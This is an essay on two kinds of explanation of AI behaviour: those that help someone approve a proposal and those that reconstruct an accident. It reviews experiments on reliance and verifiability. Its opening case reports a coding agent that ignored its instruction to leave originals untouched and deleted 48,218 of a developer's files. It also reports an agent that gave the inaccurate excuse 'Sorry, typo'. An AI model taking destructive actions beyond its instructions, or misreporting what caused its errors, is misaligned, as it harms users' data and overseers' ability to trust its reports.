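# Explanations for Deciding on an AI's Proposal and Explanations for Reconstructing What It Did

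## What the two kinds of explanation are for

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour is information that helps a particular person understand something the system has done or is about to do. Someone who must approve an AI system's proposal wants help deciding whether to accept it, while someone investigating an accident wants to know what caused it. An explanation that serves one of these readers well can be useless to the other. In September 2026, one software developer had a use for both kinds within two minutes.

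### The deletion of 48,218 files

The developer was working with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. An agent is a language model that can act by using software. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions and write code. Each action an agent takes is a tool call, in which the model writes a request, such as a command to run. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result to the model as text. Many models also write at length while they work towards an answer or action, and this text is called the chain of thought. The transcript is the stored record of one run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results.

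The agent was working on software for analysing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), it had instructions to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the test environment, a copy of the project's files called "the mirror".

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest technical account. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The script left the junctions in place but deleted the contents of the folders they led to. It logged 55,550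 deletions in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 were files in the old mirror, which had to be deleted anyway, and the other 48,218 were the developer's working files. The script also damaged the folder where Git, a version-control program, keeps the project's history, and the developer had no current copy on another machine.

All of this comes from the developer's own analysis in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* qualifies the claim with "allegedly", and Antipov notes that no one has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

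After the script finished, the agent sent the developer a message to stop and read that said "I broke something". Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported this as an apology. It was quite a good warning, because it was true, it put the bad news first, and "stop" is sensible advice to someone who may still hope to recover files from the disk. But it came too late to prevent anything, and the words quoted in the headlines didn't include the cause, which was in how the script handled the junctions.

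Before the deletion, the developer needed to know what the command would affect. One sentence could have told them that the script would follow 614 links out of the mirror and into their live project. The developer could then have refused at once, without knowing why the model had written the script that way.

After the deletion, it matters why it happened, and the junctions are only part of the answer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* both attribute the accident to the agent's failure to recognise junctions as links. Antipov's account is narrower and describes what the script did. A log can show that the script went through the junctions, but not what led the model to write it that way. The model may not have taken links into account, may have written a check that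 fails on Windows, or may have wrongly relied on a delete command to stop at a junction. Any of these would produce the same 55,550 deletions, but each would need a different repair.

Accounts of other such accidents vary in quality. In August 2026 an agent wiped a developer's profile directory, and its response was "Sorry, typo". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* gives a different cause, that the tool had mistaken the home directory for a temporary backup, which is not a typing error. In a case that Willison (2025) quoted, Claude Code had deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac. Claude read the log afterwards and pointed to a deletion command whose last item was `~/`, the shorthand for the user's entire home directory. A language model wrote that account too, but anyone with the log can check it.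 A bare self-report, meaning a model's answer when asked afterwards why it acted, can't be checked this way, and investigators have to test it like any other testimony.

### The two jobs compared

A *decision-time explanation* is an explanation a person sees when they must accept or reject an AI system's proposal before it takes effect. A *reconstruction* is an after-the-fact account of what caused a system to act as it did.

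| | Decision-time explanation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Whoever must accept or reject the proposal | An investigator: the user, the system's maker, a regulator, a court |
| Deadline | Before the action takes effect, sometimes within seconds | Days or weeks, as long as the evidence survives |
| Evidence | The proposal, the present state of affairs, and whatever the reader has time to check | The transcript, other logs, the damage itself, sometimes the model for further runs |
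| Question | Should this go ahead? | What made this happen? |
| Cost of error | A harmful action goes through, or a useful one does not | Repairs to the wrong part, blame on the wrong party, a repeat of the accident |

A good decision-time explanation moves people toward appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI system's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. Overreliance is accepting an incorrect output, as in approving the deletion script. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one. For example, a developer who distrusted the agent and rejected all eleven jobs would have lost ten good repairs.

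A reconstruction is judged by its *causal faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation names the factors that actually produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. "Sorry, typo" is highly plausible to anyone who has used a command line, but that isn't evidence that a typo was the cause.

A faithful explanation helps someone decide on a proposal less than one might expect. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out the critics' argument that even an explanation that reproduced a system's reasoning would not be enough to justify accepting its output. The critics seem right, since a system can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Suppose the agent had announced that it was deleting the old mirror in order to build a new one. That explanation would have been faithful, as far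 as anyone can tell, and it would have sounded reasonable, so the developer would have approved the deletion. A simple program that listed every path the script was going to touch might well have saved the project, even though it would have revealed nothing about the model's reasons.

A reconstruction doesn't have that freedom, though it need not be complete either. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver whose engine died because he forgot the clutch. This explanation leaves out nearly all the physics and is still true. On this view, a good explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different outcome, and an omission does harm when it leads the reader to the wrong change.

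The deletion could have been prevented at several points. Reddit users blamed the lack of a remote backup. Antipov recommends keeping a separate backup and checking deletion commands before they run. He adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which restricts the files a command can reach, does not work on Windows without an extra Linux layer. A script that stopped at junctions would also have prevented the loss. These explanations are compatible, but they are useful to different people. The developer can act on the one about backups, while Anthropic is better able to act on the one about junctions.

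Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, describe a related tension between comprehensibility and completeness. A complete explanation would report everything the system did, and few people could use it. In their review of 105 studies, they do not count a system as self-explaining if it only logs its own behaviour, because the reader has to work out the explanation from the log. Readers of transcripts have to do the same, which is feasible for an investigator with weeks to spare but usually not for a person with a command waiting for approval.

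Investigators are limited by access as well as time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that what an investigator can conclude depends first of all on what they can reach. They imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate the incident. The company that built the model has "white-box" access, so it can examine the training data and the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. The firm that deployed the assistant has "grey-box" access to prompts, logs and tool calls. An outside regulator with "black-box" access sees only inputs and outputs, and must infer the cause with much less confidence.

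By this scheme, the developer in September was a grey-box investigator, who had the script and its log but could not see inside the model. As that access would suggest, the analysis traced the lost files to the junctions but could not trace the script to anything in the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want findings that can withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator, with documented custody of the evidence. A Reddit post falls far short of that standard, even if all its numbers are right.

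### Before the output, or before the decision?

Writers on explainable AI often sort explanations by whether they come before or after something, and they usually call the later ones "post hoc". The label causes confusion because it is not always clear what the explanation comes after.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, offer a tidy way to state the problem. They compare the time of the explanation, *t*<sub>E</sub>, with the time of the thing it explains, *t*<sub>X</sub>. If *t*<sub>E</sub> < *t*<sub>X</sub> the explanation is ante hoc, and if *t*<sub>E</sub> > *t*<sub>X</sub> it is post hoc. Everything then depends on what X is. With an agent's proposal there are at least two candidates: the moment the model settles on the proposal (call it *t*<sub>M</sub>) and the moment the action takes effect (*t*<sub>A</sub>). The human decision, *t*<sub>H</sub>,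 falls between them. A decision-time explanation can therefore sit like this:

*t*<sub>M</sub> < *t*<sub>E</sub> < *t*<sub>H</sub> < *t*<sub>A</sub>

If the agent had finished its script and then written a two-line summary for an approval prompt (the request for permission that many agents show before they run a command), the summary would have come too late to influence the script but early enough for someone to stop it from running. It would be post hoc relative to the model's choice and ante hoc relative to the deletion. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, groups explanations by when they are given relative to execution. Explanations before execution justify a decision, those during execution support human oversight, and those afterwards serve audit and debugging. This grouping is close to the distinction between decision-time explanations and reconstructions, and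 is separate from the question of whether the model had already computed its answer.

An explanation written before an action can also be used afterward to reconstruct what happened. For example, a model writes its chain of thought before it acts, but an investigator may be the first person to read it, days after the damage. The order of writing still matters because only text written before the action could have influenced it, while later text can at best describe what did.

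*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* reports some critics' view that post-hoc explanations match a black-box system's real reasoning only by chance, and are mere rationalisations. This objection is better read as being about an explanation's source than its timing, since every accident investigation comes after the accident. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes explanations by source. An *introspective* explanation is based on the system's underlying decision process, whereas a *post-hoc rationalisation* comes from another system, or from an observer with no more information than any other observer would have. An outsider's guess may miss the real cause, but it doesn't have to, and the Cardiff article describes how to improve on guessing by working out what the system would have decided given slightly different information. The result is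 a simplification and will sometimes be wrong, but being produced afterwards does not make it false.

### After-action review

Some people study past actions to decide about future ones. The US Army devised after-action review in the mid-1970s as a debriefing for soldiers after training, covering what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to do better. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, turned it into a procedure for one person assessing an AI agent. Participants watched an agent play a specially built game in StarCraft II, a strategy video game. After every three decisions, they described what had happened and why they thought it had, before receiving the agent's own explanation. In the first of two studies, they also had to say whether they would let the AI make these decisions on their behalf.

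In the second study, one version of the explanation contained the agent's search tree, including the future states it predicted for each possible move, and the other reduced the tree to much more basic information about the options. With the full tree, participants could compare the predictions with what happened next and see when the agent was wrong. Participants also said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts. Both studies were qualitative, so they are better evidence of how people reason in such a review than of whether they rely on the agent more appropriately afterwards.

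*From Review to Reuse* (2026) studies how people review the work of agents that do office tasks. Participants reviewed a finished run, judged whether the agent had completed the task, and then did a follow-up task. Some runs contained errors. In one, the agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as a real European location. In another, it read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet, so a reviewer who checked only that it had read them would have missed the error. Participants checked the output, checked the workflow or cross-checked, and often combined these methods.

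After-action review uses the same evidence as reconstruction but serves the same purpose as a decision-time explanation. It needs a more accurate account of causes than a single yes-or-no decision does, because the reviewer will generalise from actions they have seen to actions they haven't. That only works if they understand what the good results depended on. By the eleventh job, the developer in September had seen ten successful repairs, which were decent evidence about repairs but very little evidence about how the agent would clear a folder full of links.

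## When an explanation improves an accept-or-reject decision

A person reviewing an AI system's proposal can err in two ways, by accepting a faulty proposal or by rejecting a sound one.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposal | The useful work goes ahead | Underreliance: someone does the work by hand, or nobody does it |
| Faulty proposal | Overreliance: the harm happens | The harm does not happen |

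*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) treats overreliance as an act, separate from how much someone trusts the system. By this definition, a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has overrelied, even if they felt uneasy about it. An explanation can therefore make people feel better informed without improving their decisions. To improve them, it has to change which proposals people accept, and the benefits of that change have to outweigh its drawbacks.

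### The cost condition

Suppose a fraction *p* of proposals is faulty. Showing an explanation raises the share of sound proposals that people accept by *h*, and the share of faulty ones by *f*. Rejecting a sound proposal costs *C*<sub>R</sub>, accepting a faulty one costs *C*<sub>A</sub>, and reading the explanation costs *r*. The explanation then helps when

(1 − *p*) × *h* × *C*<sub>R</sub> > *p* × *f* × *C*<sub>A</sub> + *r*

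The left side is the average saving per proposal from good work that people no longer reject. The right side is the added harm from faulty proposals they accept, plus the time spent reading the explanation. If the explanation makes people accept fewer faulty proposals, *f* is negative and the harm term also becomes a saving.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 proposals are faulty. Without explanations, people accept 70% of the sound proposals and 60% of the faulty ones. With explanations, they accept 75% and 62%, so they accept 60 sound proposals instead of 56 and, on average, 12.4 faulty ones instead of 12. Leaving reading time aside, accepting four more sound proposals and 0.4 more faulty ones is an improvement only if a wrong acceptance does less than ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

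A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this, because people make 67.6 correct decisions in 100 with the explanations and 64 without them, however harmful the mistakes are. The developer in September might have lost a few minutes by rejecting a sound deletion script. Accepting the faulty one did far more than ten times as much harm, so explanations with this effect would have done more harm than good.

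The time spent reading explanations can also cancel out their benefit. Suppose a wrong rejection leads to ten minutes of manual work and a wrong acceptance leads to 40 minutes of repairs. Over the 100 proposals, the explanations save 40 minutes and add 16, for a net saving of 24 minutes, or about 14 seconds per proposal. Anyone who needs longer than that to read each explanation is better off without them.

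Even when the condition holds, reviewing the proposals may be the wrong policy. If a wrong acceptance is seven times as bad as a wrong rejection, the explanations in the example reduce the total loss from 108 to 106.8, counting each wrong rejection as 1. Rejecting all 100 proposals unread would give a loss of 80. Review with explanations beats both rejecting everything and accepting everything only when a wrong acceptance is between about 2.6 and 4.8 times as bad as a wrong rejection. These reviewers are bad at spotting faults, and the explanations make them only slightly better.

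### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI systems and must detect errors in the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach, and its first precondition for success is that the overseer can detect the relevant cues. In September the relevant cues were the junctions in the mirror.

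Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the formulas for a person receiving AI advice. If *H* is the share of correct advice they accept and *F* the share of incorrect advice they accept, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first quantity, *d′*, measures discrimination and is zero when people accept faulty proposals as often as sound ones. The second, *c*, measures response bias, and a negative value means a general inclination to accept. Berger and colleagues use only cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the AI's, but the formulas work for any accept-or-reject decision.

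In the invented example, the explanations change both quantities. The last two rows below show what would have happened if only one had changed.

| | Sound proposals accepted | Faulty proposals accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 60% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Explanation | 75% | 62% | 0.37 | −0.49 |
| Only discrimination changes | 71.7% | 58.1% | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| Only willingness changes | 73.4% | 63.9% | 0.27 | −0.49 |

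If the explanations had only helped people tell sound proposals from faulty ones, they would have improved decisions however harmful each kind of mistake was, because people would have accepted more sound proposals and fewer faulty ones. If they had only made people more willing to accept proposals, they would have helped only when a wrong acceptance was less than about three and a half times as harmful as a wrong rejection. The explanations did some of both, so the break-even point was a wrong acceptance ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

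Overall acceptance rises from 68% to 72.4% in the example, but no one can tell from that increase alone which of these changes took place. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) criticizes studies that measure only how often people agree with an AI system for this reason. Someone who merely complies with a very accurate system can still perform well.

An explanation that only makes people more compliant can still improve their decisions. In Berger and colleagues' model, a person who is less accurate than the AI does better by leaning towards acceptance, even if they are poor at telling its correct proposals from its incorrect ones, and a person who is more accurate should lean towards rejection. Such an explanation therefore helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and does harm when it is less accurate, so anyone relying on this effect needs to know beforehand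 which is the case.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar separation in terms of payoffs. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who must accept the AI's advice exactly as often as the participants did, but chooses the best cases for it. The payoff gap between this decision-maker and an ideal one with no such limit is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between this decision-maker and the participants is the loss from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

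They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. Participants did accept too much advice, as the original researchers had suspected, but this did little harm to their performance. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. That result held under a more cautious estimate of the ideal, and it suggests that persuading people to trust the system less in general would have achieved little, and that they needed help finding the particular questions it would get wrong.

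### What an explanation adds

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation entirely by how much it improves a specified decision. They begin with a result that looks bad for explanations. Suppose a person has all the information *X* that the model had, as well as its prediction *Ŷ*. An ordinary explanation *Z* is a calculation from those two things. A perfect reasoner could extract everything useful in it without ever seeing it, so

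*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

where *R* is the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. Offering an explanation to such a person only makes sense if they haven't made full use of what is already in front of them. That is true of nearly everybody, and the question becomes how much they have missed.

Guo and colleagues divide this into three measurements:

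- The *theoretic value* is what a perfect reasoner gains from having the case information, compared with choosing the same action every time. If this is small, no explanation can help much.
- The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain which people's unaided decisions have not already captured.
- The *behavioural value* is the improvement when real people receive the explanation, compared with real people who don't.

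One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5, so a perfect reasoner orders one whenever the probability of disease exceeds one half. From hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated that case information would raise such a reasoner's score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score available without it. They then inferred doctors' decisions from radiology reports and found that the score could still improve by about 0.12. But none of the four kinds of explanation they examined contained much of the missing information by itself. The doctor would still have to get it from the patient's data, perhaps guided by the explanation.

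They also reanalysed two experiments on people. In Lai and Tan's study of deception, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They were right about 51% of the time on their own, while the model was right 87% of the time. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7.

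Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. They most likely helped because they made people accept more of the model's advice, since in the original study acceptance rose in the same order as accuracy. Most of the benefit of the real highlights may have come from the same effect. The confidence intervals for all three kinds overlap, so the experiment gives little reason to think the content of the explanation mattered much.

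The second experiment, also by Bansal and colleagues, asked people whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. People were about as accurate as the model, and the effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no information that people's own answers lacked. Highlighting the praise in a beer review, for example, points readers to something they have just read. A pilot study without explanations would have been enough to predict these small effects.

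This suggests building explanations around what the reader is missing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* by adapting SHAP, a common method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Their version emphasises information that people have not used in their decisions, and it reduced people's errors more than ordinary SHAP did.

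The result about perfect reasoners assumes that the person has all the information the model had, but an agent making a proposal may have read hundreds of files that its user has never opened. One sentence about what the agent found in them can be new information even to a perfect reasoner. In the September case, the links were on the developer's own disk, so the developer could have found them. A perfect reasoner would have found them, because searching takes it no effort.

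### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

For everyone else, looking takes effort. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would probably lose by not checking, and that overreliance often results from this choice.

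A simple version of the calculation shows how much cheaper checking has to be. Let *T* be the cost of doing the task oneself and *K* the cost of checking the AI's answer, and assume that neither ever goes wrong. Accepting blindly costs *p* × *C*<sub>A</sub> on average. Doing the task alone costs *T*. Checking first, and doing the task only if the answer turns out to be faulty, costs *K* + *p* × *T*. Checking is the best choice when both of these hold:

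*K* < (1 − *p*) × *T*

*K* < *p* × (*C*<sub>A</sub> − *T*)

Suppose one answer in five is faulty, the task takes ten minutes to do alone, and accepting a faulty answer wastes 40 minutes. Checking is better than doing the task alone if it takes less than eight minutes, and better than accepting blindly if it takes less than six. If accepting a faulty answer wastes only 15 minutes, checking has to take less than one minute to be better than accepting blindly, so skipping the check can be rational.

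Mazes illustrate this argument well. Vasconcelos and colleagues had people identify which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, it reduced overreliance because tracing a line is much easier than solving a maze that size.

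Giving participants the same path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving them no explanation. The words and the drawing contain the same information, and a perfect reasoner would value them equally, so the difference must come from the effort of using them. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the second inequality predicts. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

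A small change to the question can remove the advantage. If a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to one exit shows only that it can be reached. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. An explanation that shows only the recommended option has the same weakness whenever the decision depends on a comparison.

Like the path through the maze, a mathematical proof can be easier to check than to find. Fok and Weld compare such explanations to certificates in computer science. Finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours, so that no two connected points match, can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once. A proof may take years to find, but checking it only requires going through the steps, which a program can do if the proof is in a formal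 language. The reader then only has to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted.

Ordinary written proofs help fewer readers, since they must know enough to recognise a valid step. The check is also one-sided, because a gap in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, just as a proposed path that crosses a wall doesn't show that a maze has no way out. But the check works whether or not the proof describes how the model arrived at its answer. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability.

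Quick, reliable checks can make even a poor adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the classifier's correct answers, classify the remaining 90% of images themselves, and reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy. The path list that might have saved the developer's project allows the same kind of check, because the developer can search it for anything outside the mirror in seconds, however long it is.

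Most tasks researchers have studied are not like this. Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and a confidence score were enough without the explanation. The pattern is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

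Medical prognosis is one of the hard cases. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will not benefit from an operation, and the explanation lists the patient's age and kidney function as the reasons. The surgeon can't check the prediction, because the outcome is in the future and depends partly on chance. The explanation might reveal an obvious mistake, such as the use of another patient's blood result, but Fok and Weld expect this to be rare, since models often go wrong for reasons that look credible.

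Chance also complicates the four outcomes. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details, about whom the AI gives the same advice. One repays and the other defaults, so the advice is right in one case and wrong in the other. They prefer to ask whether the AI was *expected* to do better than the person. For a prognosis, "faulty" then has to mean that the recommendation was a bad bet given the available evidence, which nobody can establish from one patient's outcome.

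An explanation that verifies nothing can still change a probability estimate enough to reverse a decision. If the surgeon put the chance of benefit at 55% and had overlooked the kidney problem, a reminder might lower the estimate to 40% and change the decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman object to Fok and Weld because an explanation can be useful through its connection with the rest of the evidence, even if it doesn't reveal the answer directly.

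The objection is correct, but the two sides use different standards. Guo, Ustun and Hullman count an explanation as an improvement if the same people do better with it than without it, whereas Fok and Weld require the person and the AI together to do better than either one alone. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations that did not verify the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 7 to 10 points, but those people would still have done better by always accepting the model's answer.

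## What experiments show about explanations and people's decisions

In 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, AI recommendations with explanations helped people no more than recommendations alone. People who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Many advocates of explainable AI had hoped that people who could see an AI system's reasons would notice when the reasons were bad. The experiments did much to weaken that hope and encouraged the view that explanations persuade people without informing them.

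Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, also in 2021, blamed inattention. They tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by having them commit to an answer before seeing its recommendation. Miller (2023) reports in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* that this slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve overall performance, and that people liked these designs least. The results left open the possibility that explanations would work if people paid attention to them.

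Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, were more discouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites one that found that AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added nothing on average. Another, of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. But explanations would also have an average effect near zero if they helped with some tasks and did harm with others. Most of the recent experiments help distinguish these possibilities by counting separately how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.

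### Accepting more of everything

In their own experiment, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave advice on each listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the advice.

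Participants who saw explanations accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Their decisions were about three percentage points more accurate because most of the advice was correct and they accepted more of it. Asking people to trust the system a little more might have had the same effect. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the explanations are worth showing only if accepting wrong advice is less than about six times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

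Participants could have been right 75% of the time by accepting all the advice without reading it. The four groups in the experiment averaged between 61.8% and 66.9%. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so on balance overriding the advice made their results worse.

Half of the participants, drawn equally from those with and without explanations, also saw two separate assessments by the model, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. They accepted more of the correct advice than the others did (74.7% against 69.8%) and overrode less of the wrong advice (35.8% against 41.9%). The display changed decisions only when the two assessments agreed. The researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. The participants'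 response was understandable, because outside the laboratory two assessments based on different evidence are often more reliable when they agree. Anyone who displays such agreement needs to know whether it predicts correct advice in their own system.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with ordinary questions. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

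| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers more believable than its right ones. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised participants' confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. The drop in questions may be the most worrying effect, because a follow-up question is one way to discover that an answer is wrong.

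The explanations in both experiments were facts and arguments in favour of the answer. Kim and colleagues point out that such an explanation is about why the answer is correct and need not describe how the model arrived at it. As Fok and Weld argued, whether an explanation describes the model's process matters less for a decision like this than whether people can check the answer.

### Evidence that people can check

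In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no sources. The participants who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Reading the sources also can't explain why participants who left them unopened did slightly better than those who had none.

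Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, which also helped people reject wrong answers. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those that came with a consistent one. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions might explain the difference. But the result makes sense, because a reader can spot a contradiction without knowing anything about Brazil. This protection will weaken as models get better at writing consistent text.

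In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw eight claims of the kind that fact-checkers examine. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a percentage for the AI's certainty, and two evidence documents that participants could open with a click in the same window. They had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation.

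The participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and only 35.7% of the incorrect ones, so they distinguished the two far better than the car buyers or Theta's users did. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The documents were in the same window, which probably explains much of the contrast with Theta's links.

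Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to the good decisions. Rejecting a verdict was also unusually easy, because participants only had to ask for more research, whereas Theta's users had to commit to the opposite answer.

People read less when they were given written explanations. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Some people apparently treated the explanation as a summary of the evidence and didn't read the rest. Their decisions were about as good in this experiment, but the habit would be dangerous if an explanation were wrong about its sources.

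### Reading the model's chain of thought

A chain of thought gives the reader much more to check than a short explanation does. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether a chain of thought helps people who can't verify the answer in any other way. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them correct, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

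Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The last two columns of the table give discrimination (*d′*) and response bias (*c*), where a lower *c* means people accepted answers more readily.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
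|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw two-sided arguments, and differed mainly in being more willing to accept answers. These results are more favorable to chains of thought than the paper suggests, since Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference.

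These differences are all uncertain because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements. A seven-point gap between two groups could easily be due to chance, and the researchers give no significance tests with these figures. The experiment doesn't establish that showing people a chain of thought does harm, or that two-sided arguments are better.

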